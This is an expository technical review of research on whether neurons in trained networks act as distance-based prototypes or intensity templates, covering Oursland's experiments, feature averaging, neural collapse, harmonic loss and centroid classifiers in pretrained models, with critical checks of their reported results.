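Oursland solved this by shifting the bias so that the cluster falls on the inactive side. Lowering the example neuron's bias from −5 to −8 gives the cluster an average pre-activation of −3. If the cluster is bell-shaped, about 99.9% of its members then produce zero output. A positive output is the number of standard deviations by which an input lies beyond the new hyperplane.

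The shift keeps nearly the whole cluster at zero, but all inputs farther away on the same side also produce zero. Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, accepts this and calls the entire zero-output half-space the neuron's "prototype surface". This claim is much weaker than the original one because a half-space has no centre. An output of zero now means only that the input is on the inactive side of a boundary, as it would for a linear separator, not that the input is close to an example.

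### Scaling, clipping and shifting a trained network

The derivation shows what a neuron could compute, and in November 2024 Oursland looked for evidence of what neurons compute after training. He trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST's handwritten digits, using either ReLU or the absolute value as the activation function. Each network trained for 5,000 passes through the training images, and he repeated each experiment 20 times.

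He then altered the hidden neurons' pre-activations in three ways. Scaling multiplied them all by the same number. Clipping replaced every value above a cap with the cap. An offset shifted each neuron's values by a percentage of their range, which moved the neuron's hyperplane.

Oursland expected offsets to harm a network that relies on distances, because its hyperplanes must be in the right places. He expected scaling and clipping to harm a network that relies on intensities. He measured accuracy on the training images because the networks had learned their features from them.

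| Change to the hidden layer | ReLU network | Absolute-value network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.33% | 99.99% |
| Scaled to 1000% | 98.33% | 99.99% |
| Scaled to 10% | 98.10% | 99.98% |
| Scaled to 1% | 75.33% | 94.76% |
| Clipped at 50% of the maximum | 98.14% | 99.60% |
| Clipped at 20% | 93.84% | 88.55% |
| Offset by −3% | 98.13% | 97.86% |
| Offset by +2% | 98.14% | 98.85% |
| Offset by −10% | 96.55% | 86.25% |
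| Offset by +25% | 81.60% | 23.43% |

Oursland reported that both networks kept their accuracy when he scaled the hidden layer to between 10% and 200%, or clipped it at 50% of the maximum or higher. But the ReLU network kept its accuracy only for offsets between −3% and +2%, and the absolute-value network fell below 99% for offsets outside −1% to +1%. He concluded that the networks rely mainly on distances.

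Oursland wrote that the changes within the stable ranges were not statistically significant, with p-values above 0.05, but his tables give p-values of about 0.00003 for the absolute-value network and 0.000000003 for the ReLU network when scaled to 10%. They also give tiny p-values for several rows labelled "baseline", which should not differ from the baseline. The sizes of the accuracy changes are more reliable than these tests.

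### Why the test cannot separate the two readings

The output layer explains why the networks tolerate scaling. An output neuron with weights u and bias c computes the score u·h + c, where h is the vector of hidden activations. For both ReLU and the absolute value, multiplying every hidden pre-activation by a positive number s multiplies h by s, so the score becomes s(u·h) + c. If the output biases are zero, every score is multiplied by s and the highest score stays the highest, regardless of what the activations represent.

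Output biases matter only when s is small enough for c to outweigh s(u·h), which would explain the loss of accuracy at 1%. Oursland considered a related explanation, that the softmax step in the training objective might hide the effect of scaling, but rejected it as incomplete because it did not account for this loss. He suggested a complex interplay between scaling and different types of features, but the output biases are a simpler explanation.

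Offsets, by contrast, can change which class wins, because each output neuron weights the hidden neurons differently. For example, a network could have three hidden neurons designed as intensity detectors, with the first neuron's activation as the score for class A and the sum of the other two as the score for class B. With activations of 5, 2 and 2, class A wins by 5 to 4. It still wins if all three activations are multiplied by 10 or by 0.1, or clipped at 5. But adding 2 to each activation gives class B the higher score, 8 to 7.

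Like Oursland's networks, this network of intensity detectors tolerates scaling and clipping but not offsets. Reversing the signs of its output weights makes small activations count in favour of a class but leaves the network just as sensitive to the offset. This pattern of sensitivity therefore cannot be evidence for either the intensity or the distance reading.

The changes also differed in size. If a neuron's pre-activations follow a bell curve around zero and reach four standard deviations in each direction, clipping at half the maximum would affect only the 2.3% of images above two standard deviations. An offset of 3% of the range would shift the pre-activation for every image by 0.24 standard deviations.

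Clipping was even milder for the absolute-value network. According to Oursland's formula, the cap applied before the activation function and only to high values, so a large negative pre-activation was not capped and became a large positive activation.

Despite this, the absolute-value network lost 11 percentage points when the cap fell from 50% to 20%. It was evidently using differences among fairly large activations as well as those close to zero.

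Oursland explained the absolute-value network's greater sensitivity to offsets by saying that each of its neurons selects only the feature at its hyperplane, while a ReLU neuron accepts several. A simpler reason is that a small offset changes the output of every absolute-value neuron but has no effect on a ReLU neuron whose pre-activation is well below zero.

The results show that accuracy depends on the positions of the hyperplanes, but this is also true of linear separators. One cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a hyperplane originally ran through the middle of a class or through the gap between two classes.

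### An outside review and the author's concessions

Oursland, an independent researcher, posted the paper on the open-review platform Qeios in December 2024. In *Review of: "Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics"*, Valle (2025) found the topic intriguing but asked for more mathematical rigour. Oursland had acknowledged in the paper that "intensity metric" lacked a precise definition, and Valle replied that "distance metric" also needed a clearer definition. Valle did not see how either concept related to the offsets, scaling and clipping.

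Valle also compared the paper with its published code. The paper's equation implied 784 hidden neurons, while the code had 128. The paper gave two formulas for the scaling factor, p and (1 − p)r, where p is the percentage and r is the neuron's range. The second, used in the offset test, cannot be right as printed, because at an offset of zero it would multiply each neuron's pre-activation by its range instead of leaving it unchanged. A factor of 1 − p fits the results better. It would make every neuron's output constant at an offset of 100%, where accuracy did fall to between 9% and 10%, about what a network would score by always giving the same digit.

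Valle's last objection was that a network with one hidden layer is a narrow basis for claims about modern deep learning. Oursland had already called, in his conclusion, for more work on how distance computations combine across layers. He had also conceded that his intensity tests were less conclusive than his distance tests. There was no agreed definition of an intensity feature, so he had chosen changes that seemed likely to disrupt one.

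Oursland nevertheless doubted that intensity features exist, and compared the search for them to looking for Bigfoot. He argued that distances have a clear statistical definition, but that he could find no statistical measure of intensity that could be written as a linear equation. Minsky and Papert's log-odds for independent clues are such a measure and a well-defined alternative to distance, although they express support for a conclusion rather than the amount of a feature.

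He also argued that doubling a strong signal ought to make it stronger, yet doubling did not change the networks' decisions. If intensity lies in the relative values of different neurons, he wrote, it begins to resemble a distance. But comparing relative values does not require a stored point. For example, doubling two candidates' vote counts does not change the winner, even though vote counts are not distances.

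### Forcing the outputs to be large or small

In February 2025, Oursland built networks that had to represent each class in a particular way, rather than altering trained ones, and compared how well they learned. All had 128 hidden neurons, and he trained each design 20 times on MNIST.

The standard training objective, cross-entropy, rewards a network for giving the correct class the highest output. Adding a ReLU or an absolute value after the second linear layer makes all the outputs zero or positive, so the correct class must have a large value. Oursland called this an intensity representation. Negating these outputs makes them all zero or negative, so the correct class must have the smallest value before negation. He called this a distance representation.

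He left out the second layer's biases in the main experiment. With biases, a network could learn the opposite representation and shift it back into the allowed range.

| Network | Steps after the second linear layer | Test accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | none | 96.62% | 0.17 |
| ReLU2 | ReLU | 56.31% | 19.31 |
| ReLU2-Neg | ReLU, change of sign | 96.46% | 0.17 |
| Abs | none | 95.87% | 0.22 |
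| Abs2 | absolute value | 95.95% | 0.17 |
| Abs2-Neg | absolute value, change of sign | 92.25% | 2.07 |

Each network is named for its hidden layer's activation function. The ReLU networks fit the hypothesis that networks are biased toward distances, because the intensity version failed and the distance version did not. The absolute-value networks contradict it, because their intensity version matched the ordinary network while their distance version was 3.7 points worse. Oursland acknowledged that this complicated his hypothesis. The result is awkward because his derivation applies most directly to the absolute value.

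Permanently inactive output neurons can explain ReLU2's failure without relying on either reading. For any one digit, about 90% of the training images show a different digit, and each of these images pushes that digit's output down. Once an output neuron's pre-activation is negative for every image, its ReLU has no gradient and training can no longer change the neuron. Oursland found that 33% of the output neurons were permanently inactive and 53.5% were active for fewer than 5% of inputs. If a third of the ten outputs are always zero, the network can correctly classify at most about two-thirds of the images, apart from ties.

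Because of the change of sign, training must raise the pre-activation inside the ReLU to lower the output of ReLU2-Neg. The 90% of images that show other digits therefore keep the neuron active instead of switching it off. Oursland gave the dead-neuron explanation himself, but still took the result as evidence that ReLU networks have a natural bias towards distances. Abs2 is a useful control because it also has to give the correct class a large value, but its neurons cannot die. It learned without difficulty.

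Oursland attributes the weakness of Abs2-Neg to the fact that its hyperplane cannot pass through a class's ideal centre alone. In the 128-dimensional space of hidden activations, it must also pass through 127 other points. Some of these may lie close to examples of other digits, which would then also produce small values. Oursland thereby concedes the main weakness of the distance reading, which is that an example of the wrong class can also produce a small output.

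### A layer with one explicit prototype

To avoid this problem, Oursland replaced the second linear layer with one he called OffsetL2. For each class it computes

yᵢ = ‖αᵢ ⊙ (h − μᵢ)‖,

where h is the vector of hidden activations, μᵢ is a learned point, αᵢ is a learned scale for each coordinate, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. This is a true distance neuron, similar to those in a radial basis function network. An output of zero now identifies a single point, provided that no scale is zero.

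| Hidden layer | OffsetL2 | OffsetL2 with change of sign |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 97.33% | 97.36% |
| Absolute value | 97.61% | 97.56% |

All four versions were more accurate than the networks with linear output layers. OffsetL2 has 2,560 parameters in the output layer instead of 1,280, so some of the improvement may come from its size.

Oursland took the nearly equal results in each row as confirmation that explicit prototypes solve the problem. The results also show that the networks learned about equally well whether the smallest or the largest distance marked the correct class. With the change of sign, the correct class is the one whose stored point is closest to h. Without it, the correct class is the one whose stored point is farthest from h, so that point cannot be a typical example of the class.

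Several results reported in the study are inconsistent. Oursland's main table gives ReLU2 an accuracy of 56.31%, but his discussion gives 47.20%. For Abs2-Neg, the table gives 92.25% and the discussion gives 90.08%. He wrote that the two ordinary networks did not differ significantly, with a p-value of 0.26, but the means and standard deviations in the table imply a t-statistic of about 12. He also called ReLU2-Neg "statistically comparable" to the ordinary ReLU network while reporting a p-value below 0.001.

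The length of training is also unclear. Oursland labelled the main table as the result of 5,000 passes through the data without output biases. The table that introduces OffsetL2 repeats those accuracies and standard deviations, but its caption lists 50,000 passes and most of its labels indicate that the networks had biases. If the older networks were trained for only 5,000 passes and OffsetL2 for 50,000, the comparison would be unfair.

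Other figures suggest that the main table's label is the mistake. In the November 2024 study, Oursland trained similar ReLU networks for 5,000 passes and got a test accuracy of 95.61%, about one percentage point below the 96.62% in the table. A separate set of runs with output biases gave 95.69%. In every set of figures, ReLU2 fails, Abs2-Neg is somewhat worse than the others, and the remaining networks are close together.

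### Gradients as shares of responsibility

Oursland's paper on gradient descent, from December 2025, turned from what neurons represent to how training changes them. Suppose that a network computes distances d₁, …, d_K from an input to K prototypes, and let

L = log Σ exp(−dⱼ).

Small distances dominate this sum, so −L is a smooth approximation to the smallest distance, never above it and at most log K below it. Maximizing L brings at least one prototype close to the input.

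Changing one distance dⱼ affects only its own term, exp(−dⱼ), whose derivative is −exp(−dⱼ). The derivative of a logarithm divides this by the whole sum, which gives

∂L/∂dⱼ = −rⱼ, where rⱼ = exp(−dⱼ) / Σ exp(−dₖ).

The numbers rⱼ are positive and add up to 1. In a mixture model, which treats the data as coming from several overlapping clusters, rⱼ is called the responsibility of cluster j. It is the probability that cluster j produced the input, if all clusters are equally likely beforehand.

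For distances of 1, 2 and 4, the responsibilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. A small training step that increases L reduces the first distance about 20 times as much as the third. The prototypes closest to an input therefore move towards it the most, and different prototypes come to specialize in different inputs.

Expectation-maximization (EM), the classical method for fitting mixture models, weights its updates in the same way. It calculates the responsibilities, then refits each cluster to the data, weighting each point by the cluster's responsibility for it. Oursland calls ordinary training on such an objective "implicit EM". He adds that the two methods follow different paths and that the term does not imply a guarantee of convergence. He credits the identity to classical statistics, where it is a case of Fisher's identity, and claims only to have noticed how widely it applies to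 neural networks.

Cross-entropy adds a term for the correct class, y. If dⱼ is minus the network's output for class j, the loss is d_y + log Σ exp(−dₖ), and its gradient is 1 − r_y for the correct class and −rⱼ for every other class. With the same three distances and the second class correct, the gradients are −0.71, 0.74 and −0.04. Training lowers the loss, so it reduces the second distance and increases the other two, most strongly for the wrong class with the highest output.

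This is the ordinary softmax gradient with its sign reversed. The identity holds equally well if the outputs are scores that measure evidence, because calling −z a distance does not change the calculation. In the July 2026 revision, Oursland states that the identity is purely algebraic and does not depend on the distance reading. The reading supplies the meaning that justifies the word "inference". The identity describes training accurately under either reading, so it cannot help to choose between them.

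The identity also provides little evidence about the hidden ReLU neurons at the centre of the dispute, because it requires outputs that compete through a shared sum, as class scores do under cross-entropy. Oursland notes that independent outputs have no responsibilities. Hidden ReLU neurons also lack a shared sum, and their gradients depend on how later layers use them.

The revised paper argues that exp(−d) is the natural way to turn a Mahalanobis distance into a probability. But a Gaussian density falls off as exp(−½D²). Applying exp(−d) to a single neuron's |z| gives a distribution with a sharp peak and heavier tails. Oursland supplies an exact version later in the same paper. Each prototype has a square matrix W and a vector of biases b, and the quantity that replaces the distance is

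½‖Wx + b‖² − log|det W|.

The determinant, det W, is the factor by which W changes volumes. With this term, the objective equals the likelihood of a mixture of Gaussians, apart from a constant. But each prototype then needs as many neurons as there are inputs. For images of 784 pixels, that is 784 neurons and 614,656 weights per prototype.

### An autoencoder without a decoder

The volume term also prevents a trivial solution in which the network shrinks its weights until every distance is zero and every input seems to match every prototype. In January 2026, Oursland used this prediction to design a network with only an encoder, a single layer of 64 ReLU neurons. A standard sparse autoencoder also has a decoder, which reconstructs the original input from the features the encoder computes.

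Its training objective had three parts. The first, the smooth minimum distance, favored having at least one neuron with a small output. The second penalized neurons whose outputs hardly varied, and the third penalized correlations between neurons. The last two substituted for the volume term.

Oursland trained versions on MNIST with different parts of the objective. With the first part alone, all 64 neurons stopped varying, as he had predicted. Adding the variance penalty kept every neuron varying but left them highly redundant, with a score of 1,875 on his measure of correlation. Adding the third part reduced the score to 29.

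A version with only the two penalties did equally well, with no dead neurons and a redundancy score of 28. The distance term mainly spread the responsibilities more evenly. The comparison did not measure how useful the features were for recognizing digits, so it does not show how much the distance term contributes to that usefulness.

To test whether the full version's features were useful, Oursland trained a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on them and compared it with one trained on features from a standard sparse autoencoder of the same width.

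| Measure | Network without a decoder | Standard sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 93.4% | 90.3% |
| Neurons active per image | 17.2 of 64 | 32.2 of 64 |
| Parameters | 50,240 | 101,200 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.143 | 0.026 |

The standard autoencoder was a weak baseline. A linear classifier trained directly on the pixels reaches about 92% accuracy, which is higher than the accuracy obtained from the autoencoder's features. Oursland did not tune either network, and he lists other limits, including the small data set, the single layer and the lack of any test on language models. The standard autoencoder has the lower reconstruction error partly because it was the only network trained for reconstruction.

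Probe accuracy can't be used to tell whether small or large activations indicate a match, because a probe can give any feature a negative weight. The activity figures are more informative. On a typical image, 17.2 of the 64 neurons are active and the other 46.8 output zero, so if zero means a match, the image matches about 47 prototypes perfectly. The responsibilities are consistent with this count. In the experiment with different parts of the objective, their average entropy was 3.85, the same as if responsibility were divided equally among 47 neurons.

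Oursland describes the neurons as specializing so that each image activates only a few of them. This description is natural if the active neurons are the relevant ones, but in the distance reading they are the ones that do not match the image.

When Oursland displayed each neuron's weights as an image, many were recognizable as digits, with a digit-shaped region of one sign surrounded by weights of the other. He took these images to be prototypes. The sign of the weights on the digit's strokes would help to show whether a neuron measures distance from the prototype or works as an ordinary template. If those weights are negative, an image of that digit lowers the pre-activation and tends to produce zero, as it should if the neuron measures distance. If they are positive, the image raises the pre-activation, as it would with a template.

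## What training makes of the weights

Oursland displayed digit-shaped weights. Whether training generally turns weight vectors into prototypes like these depends on the layer. A classifier's labels assign a class to each output neuron, but they do not specify what a hidden neuron should respond to.

### How hidden neurons come to average clusters

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved what ordinary training does to hidden ReLU neurons on one simple kind of data. The inputs form k clusters in d dimensions. The cluster centres all have length √d and are at right angles to one another. Each input is a centre plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. Roughly half the clusters are positive and the rest negative, and the network receives only these two labels.

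The network has one hidden layer. Half of its neurons, the positive ones, add to the output, and the other half subtract from it. The sign of the output is the network's answer. The output weights are fixed, so training changes only the hidden neurons' weights and biases, which start very close to zero.

Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. According to the theorem, every positive neuron's weight vector approaches the same multiple of the sum of all the positive centres. The negative neurons do the same with the negative centres, and the biases stay close to zero. The neurons on each side end up nearly identical to one another, and none becomes a prototype of a single cluster.

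The proof follows the weights through training.

1. Each step adds to a positive neuron's weights a small multiple of every positive example that activates it, and subtracts a small multiple of every negative example that does.
2. Whatever its random starting weights, a neuron is active on some examples from every cluster. The starting weights are so small that the first step outweighs them. From then on, every positive example activates every positive neuron.
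3. The multiple is larger for examples that the network classifies less confidently. An example that lags behind therefore catches up, and the multiples stay almost equal.
4. The clusters have similar numbers of examples, so they contribute similar amounts to the weights. Most of the noise cancels out.

A positive neuron could specialize in one positive cluster only if the others left it inactive, and the second step rules that out.

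### Why an average is fragile

Li and colleagues ran an experiment with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, and this example uses the same sizes. Each centre has length √3,072, or about 55.4. A positive neuron's weights are the sum of the five positive centres divided by 3,072, a negative neuron's weights are the same for the five negative centres, and both biases are zero. At the first positive centre, the positive neuron's pre-activation is 1 and the negative neuron's is 0.

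Subtracting a tenth of each of the five positive centres from this input lowers the positive neuron's pre-activation by 0.1 per centre, and adding a tenth of each of the five negative centres raises the negative neuron's by the same amount. Both pre-activations are then 0.5, and any larger change of this kind reverses the answer. The change is only √(d/k), or 17.5, units long.

The random noise in a typical example is three times as long, about 55 units, but it points in no particular direction, so it shifts each neuron's pre-activation by only about 0.04. The network can therefore classify ordinary examples almost perfectly and still fail on nearly all examples altered in this way.

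A network with one neuron per cluster is more robust. Each neuron's weights are its cluster's centre divided by 3,072, and its bias is −½, so it is active only near that cluster. If an input starts at a cluster's centre, subtracting half of that centre, a change of 27.7 units, brings every neuron to zero and produces a tie. For a neuron on the other side to become more active than the original one, the change must exceed 39.2 units, half the distance between two centres. The advantage over averaging grows in proportion to √k, where k is the number of clusters. Li and colleagues proved that a robust network of this kind exists for their data, but gradient descent does not find it.

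The averaged neurons fit both the template and distance readings of an activation. In the template reading, a positive neuron's weights are the average of the positive centres, and a larger output means a better match. In the distance reading, an output of zero would mean that the input matches the negative clusters, because the neuron's hyperplane passes through every negative centre in the example. It does so only because all the centres in this data model are perpendicular to one another, which puts the negative centres at right angles to the weights. The hyperplane also passes through the origin, which is not the centre of any cluster.

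### Finer labels

Training produces different weights when the labels name each example's cluster. Li and colleagues analysed a network with one output per cluster and a few hidden neurons reserved for each output. During training, each neuron's weights approach a multiple of its own cluster's centre. Examples from the other positive clusters now count against the neuron's output instead of for it, so they no longer blend into its weights. Adding the positive clusters' probabilities and subtracting the negative clusters' turns this network into a yes-or-no classifier that withstands changes to its input of a size proportional to √d.

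Even with finer labels, a network could classify well without learning separate prototypes. Suppose the weights of each cluster's neuron are its own centre plus the sum of all the centres on its side, with the total divided by d. The neuron outputs 2 for its own cluster and 1 for the others on its side, so the network still names the right cluster. This network is about as fragile as the averaging one, but gradient descent does not arrive at it.

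The theorem applies only when d is at least proportional to k¹⁰, which, taken literally, would mean about ten billion dimensions for ten clusters. Li and colleagues point out that their conditions may not be the tightest possible, and averaging appeared in their experiment with 3,072 dimensions. It persisted when they increased the training set from 1,000 to 50,000 examples, made the centres unequal in length, or tilted them slightly away from right angles. However, it depended on a small learning rate and small starting weights.

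They ran a test on photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They took a network already trained on those classes, replaced its last layer with a small two-layer ReLU network, and trained only the new part. They trained one version to distinguish all ten classes and another to distinguish only the first five from the last five. The mean activations of each class served as the cluster centres.

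With two labels, each weight vector had similar cosines with the five class means on its own side and lower cosines with the other five. With ten labels, each weight vector aligned mainly with one class mean. This matches the theorem, although each weight vector was an average over three neurons, which could make individual neurons look more alike than they were.

Li and colleagues also trained whole networks from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10, some to learn ten classes and others to learn two (odd and even, for MNIST). On both data sets, the ten-class networks stayed more accurate under attack. This agrees with the theory but does not confirm its mechanism, because the researchers measured accuracy and did not examine the weights. Ten labels also give a network more information, which could help in other ways.

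In the artificial data, training on attacked examples also moved the weights towards individual centres, but less completely than finer labels did, and the network was slightly less robust.

### Sharper activation functions

The activation function can also push hidden neurons towards prototypes. In *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, Krotov and Hopfield (2016) trained networks on handwritten digits using the activation function ReLU(z)^p, where p = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU neuron. As they increased p, the hidden neurons' weights changed from features shared by many digits to patterns resembling whole digits.

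This may be because, with a large p, the best-matching neuron decides the answer almost alone, so its weights have to cover the whole digit. Suppose one hidden neuron has a pre-activation of 10 and ten others each have 8. With p = 1, the ten together outweigh the one by 8 to 1, so the answer depends on many partial matches. With p = 20, the single neuron's activation is about 87 times that of any other, and it outweighs all ten together by nearly 9 to 1.

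The prototypes that emerge at high powers are templates, and a neuron's output is largest for the input that best matches its template. They also result from an unusual activation function. Ordinary ReLU neurons are at the low-power end of this family of networks, where features are shared.

### Output weights and class means

Standard training can produce prototypes in output layers. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training*, found that several changes occur together when a classifier's training continues after it has fitted all the training examples.

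- The last hidden layer's activations for each class shrink towards the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their overall mean, approach equal lengths and spread as far apart as possible. With three classes, they point 120° apart. With K classes, the cosine between any two is −1/(K − 1).
- The output weights line up with these means.
- The linear classifier comes to choose the class with the nearest mean.

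The last result follows from the others because, among prototypes of equal length, the one nearest to a given vector always has the largest dot product with it. A linear layer makes the same choice if its weight vectors are the means scaled by a common factor and its biases correct for the overall mean.

Each output neuron is then a template for its class, and its weight vector points towards an average of real activations. But the vector need not equal that average. Increasing its length continues to reduce cross-entropy, so it can keep growing after its direction has settled.

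Many current networks are far from complete collapse. Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, point out that pretrained models often stop training early or learn without class labels. They measured the class radius R, which is the typical distance of a class's examples from their mean, divided by the length of that mean. R would be zero after complete collapse. In DINOv3 7B, a large image network that learned without labels, R averaged 1.50 over the thousand classes of ImageNet photographs, so a typical photograph was farther from its class mean than the mean was from the origin.

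### Harmonic loss

A designer can also make the output weights into locations by changing the last layer. Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, replaced each class's dot product with a distance, dᵢ = ‖wᵢ − x‖, where x is the last hidden layer's activation vector and wᵢ is the class's weight vector. The probability of class i is

pᵢ = dᵢ^(−n) / Σ dⱼ^(−n),

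and the loss is −log p for the correct class, as in cross-entropy. The exponent n sets how sharply the probability favours the nearest class. For distances of 1, 2 and 4, the probabilities are 57%, 29% and 14% if n = 1, and 76%, 19% and 5% if n = 2.

In D dimensions, the relative differences between random distances shrink to about 1/√D, so Baek and colleagues suggest an exponent of about √D, which is about 28 for vectors of 768 numbers.

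The first toy example in "Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models" has two classes, with one point each, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Training with cross-entropy keeps increasing the weights, because the probability of the correct class approaches 1 only as the scores grow without limit. With harmonic loss, the weights stop growing when each class's weight vector coincides with its point, since the probability is then 1.

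In the second toy example, five classes have one point each, and one of the points, (0, 0), lies in the middle of the other four. The harmonic layer classified all five almost perfectly, and its weight vectors matched the points. The cross-entropy layer did not, according to Baek and colleagues, because no straight line separates the middle point from the rest.

The missing biases are a better explanation. Baek and colleagues define the cross-entropy scores without biases, so at (0, 0) every class scores zero and gets a probability of 20%, whatever its weights. With biases, a linear layer can solve the problem. Suppose the outer classes are at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and each has its own point as weights and a bias of −1. The middle class has zero weights and zero bias. At (0, 0), the middle class scores 0 and the others −1. At (1, 1), the correct class scores 1, the middle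 class 0, and the others −1 or −3. This is nearest-prototype classification written as a linear rule. The toy example shows that harmonic loss finds prototypes, but it doesn't show that distances can separate classes that linear scores can't.

In both toy examples, each class has a single point, so the example is also the class centre. A real class has many different examples, and one weight vector cannot equal all of them. The loss can reach zero only if the earlier layers map every example of a class to the same point, which is the first part of neural collapse. If some spread remains, the formula does not require the weight vector to be exactly the mean.

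Baek and colleagues also tested harmonic loss on small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by 31. The network stores a learned vector for each number. With harmonic loss, these vectors formed an almost perfect circle in nearly every run of one architecture, while those of the standard network often did not. The harmonic networks needed the same amount of training data as standard ones or less. They also showed less grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it can handle new ones.

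These results concern how vectors are arranged at the network's input. They suggest that the choice of output layer affects the rest of the network, but they are not evidence that the output weights are class centres. The same applies to Baek and colleagues' report that a version of the language model GPT-2 developed more interpretable representations with harmonic loss.

The formula also affects predictions for inputs unlike the training data. If x is very far from all the class weight vectors, its distances to them are nearly equal, so the probabilities are too. With two weight vectors one unit apart, an x that is 1,000 units from one and 1,001 from the other gets probabilities of 50.7% and 49.3%, even with n = 28. A linear layer would instead become more confident as x moved farther out. As with Gaussian neurons above ReLU layers, this holds only for the last layer's input.

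### Other measures of distance

Baek and colleagues claimed scale invariance as one advantage of harmonic loss. Multiplying all the distances by the same number leaves the probabilities unchanged. Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026) corrected this claim in *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers*, noting that scaling x and the weight vectors together changes all the distances in proportion, but scaling x alone does not. For example, with class centres at (1, 0) and (3, 0), the point (1.5, 0) is closer to the first centre, but doubling it gives (3, 0), the second centre.

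Their main question was whether Euclidean distance is the best choice. They kept the harmonic formula and tried many alternatives, including these:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Manhattan | The sum of the differences in all coordinates |
| Chebyshev | The largest difference in any one coordinate |
| Bray–Curtis | The sum of the differences, divided by the sum of the coordinates' sizes |
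| Mahalanobis | Distance after correcting for the data's variation |
| Cosine | The angle between the vectors, whatever their lengths |

Researchers trained several kinds of image network on five data sets and three kinds of language model on web text. Cosine distance did best overall on images, often matching or improving on the accuracy of cross-entropy and Euclidean harmonic loss. Cross-entropy remained a strong baseline on TinyImageNet, the hardest image set. Mahalanobis distance sometimes produced very distinct clusters, but it took more computation and was less stable on difficult tasks. Cosine distance also did well in two of the three kinds of language model. In the third, based on Qwen2, no measure gave a satisfactory balance of results.

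Cosine distance is the most successful measure, but its success only weakly supports treating prototypes as locations. The distance is zero between the weight vector and any positive multiple of it, so only the vector's direction matters. Once both vectors have length 1, Euclidean distance and dot product give the same ranking, so the distance and template pictures coincide for this measure.

Some of the differences between measures cannot come from geometry. In their summary of the language results, Miller-Golub and colleagues recommend Minkowski distance with p = 2 as a strong alternative and describe Euclidean distance as rarely dominant. Minkowski distance adds up the coordinate differences raised to the power p and takes the p-th root, so with p = 2 it is Euclidean distance. Any difference in their performance must come from something else, such as other settings or random variation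 between runs.

Their measure of interpretability is also a poor test for prototypes. It is the share of variation in the last hidden layer that lies along the two main axes, and they take a larger share to mean clearer structure. Complete neural collapse would score low. With 100 equally common classes, the class means would vary equally along 99 axes, so the top two would account for only about 2% of the variation. Bray–Curtis and Chebyshev distances most consistently concentrated the variation on a few axes, but this does not show that their weight vectors are closer to class means.

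### Class means in pretrained networks

Avidan and colleagues tested how well class means work as classifiers in networks that weren't designed to use them. They recorded one activation vector per input from 36 pretrained networks for images, sound and text, without further training. For the image networks, the task was to identify ImageNet's thousand classes. For the language models, it was to predict a missing or following word, out of 320, in simple children's stories.

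For each class, they averaged the activation vectors to get a centroid and rescaled it to length 1. An input's score for a class is its dot product with that unit centroid, and the input is assigned to the class with the highest score. When scoring an example, they left it out of its own class's centroid.

This classifier is a row of template neurons, and it does not always choose the nearest centroid. With centroids at (10, 0) and (0, 1), the input (3, 2) scores 3 for the first class and 2 for the second. The classifier therefore chooses the first class, even though the input is 7.3 units from the first centroid and only 3.2 from the second.

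Avidan and colleagues compared these centroids with linear classifiers trained on 90% of the same activation vectors, and tested both on the remaining 10%.

| Networks | Accuracy of centroids | Gain from a trained linear classifier | Correlation of accuracy across classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (15) | 81.2% | 4.7 points | 0.87 |
| Sound (3) | 61.3% | 8.8 points | 0.82 |
| Text, missing word (4) | 71.5% | 12.1 points | 0.58 |
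| Text, next word (14) | 52.2% | 6.3 points | 0.76 |

The first column comes from the full data and the other two from the 90/10 comparison. The last column shows the extent to which the same classes were easy or hard for both classifiers.

Avidan and colleagues describe the overall gap between the trained classifier and the centroids as small, which is fair for images. For the missing-word models, however, the trained classifier made roughly two-fifths fewer errors than the centroids. Avidan and colleagues leave open what additional structure it uses.

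The gap was smallest for the three image networks trained with class labels, at 1.6 points or less, as expected from neural collapse. Two of the three had also been trained on ImageNet's own labels, so they had probably seen the test images before.

A small gap in accuracy does not mean that the weights are the same, because two different sets of weight vectors can classify most inputs alike. The comparison also used newly trained classifiers, so it does not show whether a network's own output weights resemble its class means.

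Centroids were most accurate in the last layer of the image networks, but one to three blocks earlier in the next-word models. In Qwen3-32B, for example, accuracy peaked at 56.6% in layer 61 of 64 and dropped to 47.0% in the final layer, which feeds the model's own output weights.

### What the sparse prototype code is

Avidan and colleagues obtained their main result by randomly rotating each class's examples around their centroid. This leaves the centroids, the class radii and the distances between examples of the same class unchanged. In DINOv3 7B, the rotation raised accuracy from 85.5% to 100%.

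High-dimensional geometry explains the jump. As calculated earlier, a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given centroid, so after rotation hardly any of the variation affects the scores. Before rotation, the cosine for a class's strongest rival averages 0.12, almost eight times as much. The errors arise because photographs of one class vary in the direction of other classes.

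A rough calculation for DINOv3 7B shows the size of the effect. If the scores are scaled so that an average example scores 1 for its own class, it scores 0.29 for the strongest rival, a lead of 0.71. The standard deviation of its own-class score is the class radius times the figure for the class's own centroid, or 1.50 × 0.24 = 0.36. For the rival's score, it is 1.50 × 0.12 = 0.18. The two scores are almost uncorrelated, so the lead has a standard deviation of about 0.40. If the lead followed a bell curve, the rival's score would be higher about 4% of the time.

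The full theory does this calculation for 20 rivals at once. Across the 36 networks, its predictions of which classes were easy or hard had an average correlation of 0.95 with the real accuracies. It needs one adjustment for each network, because extreme scores occur more often than they would in a bell curve. Without the adjustment, it overestimates accuracy by 6 points on average.

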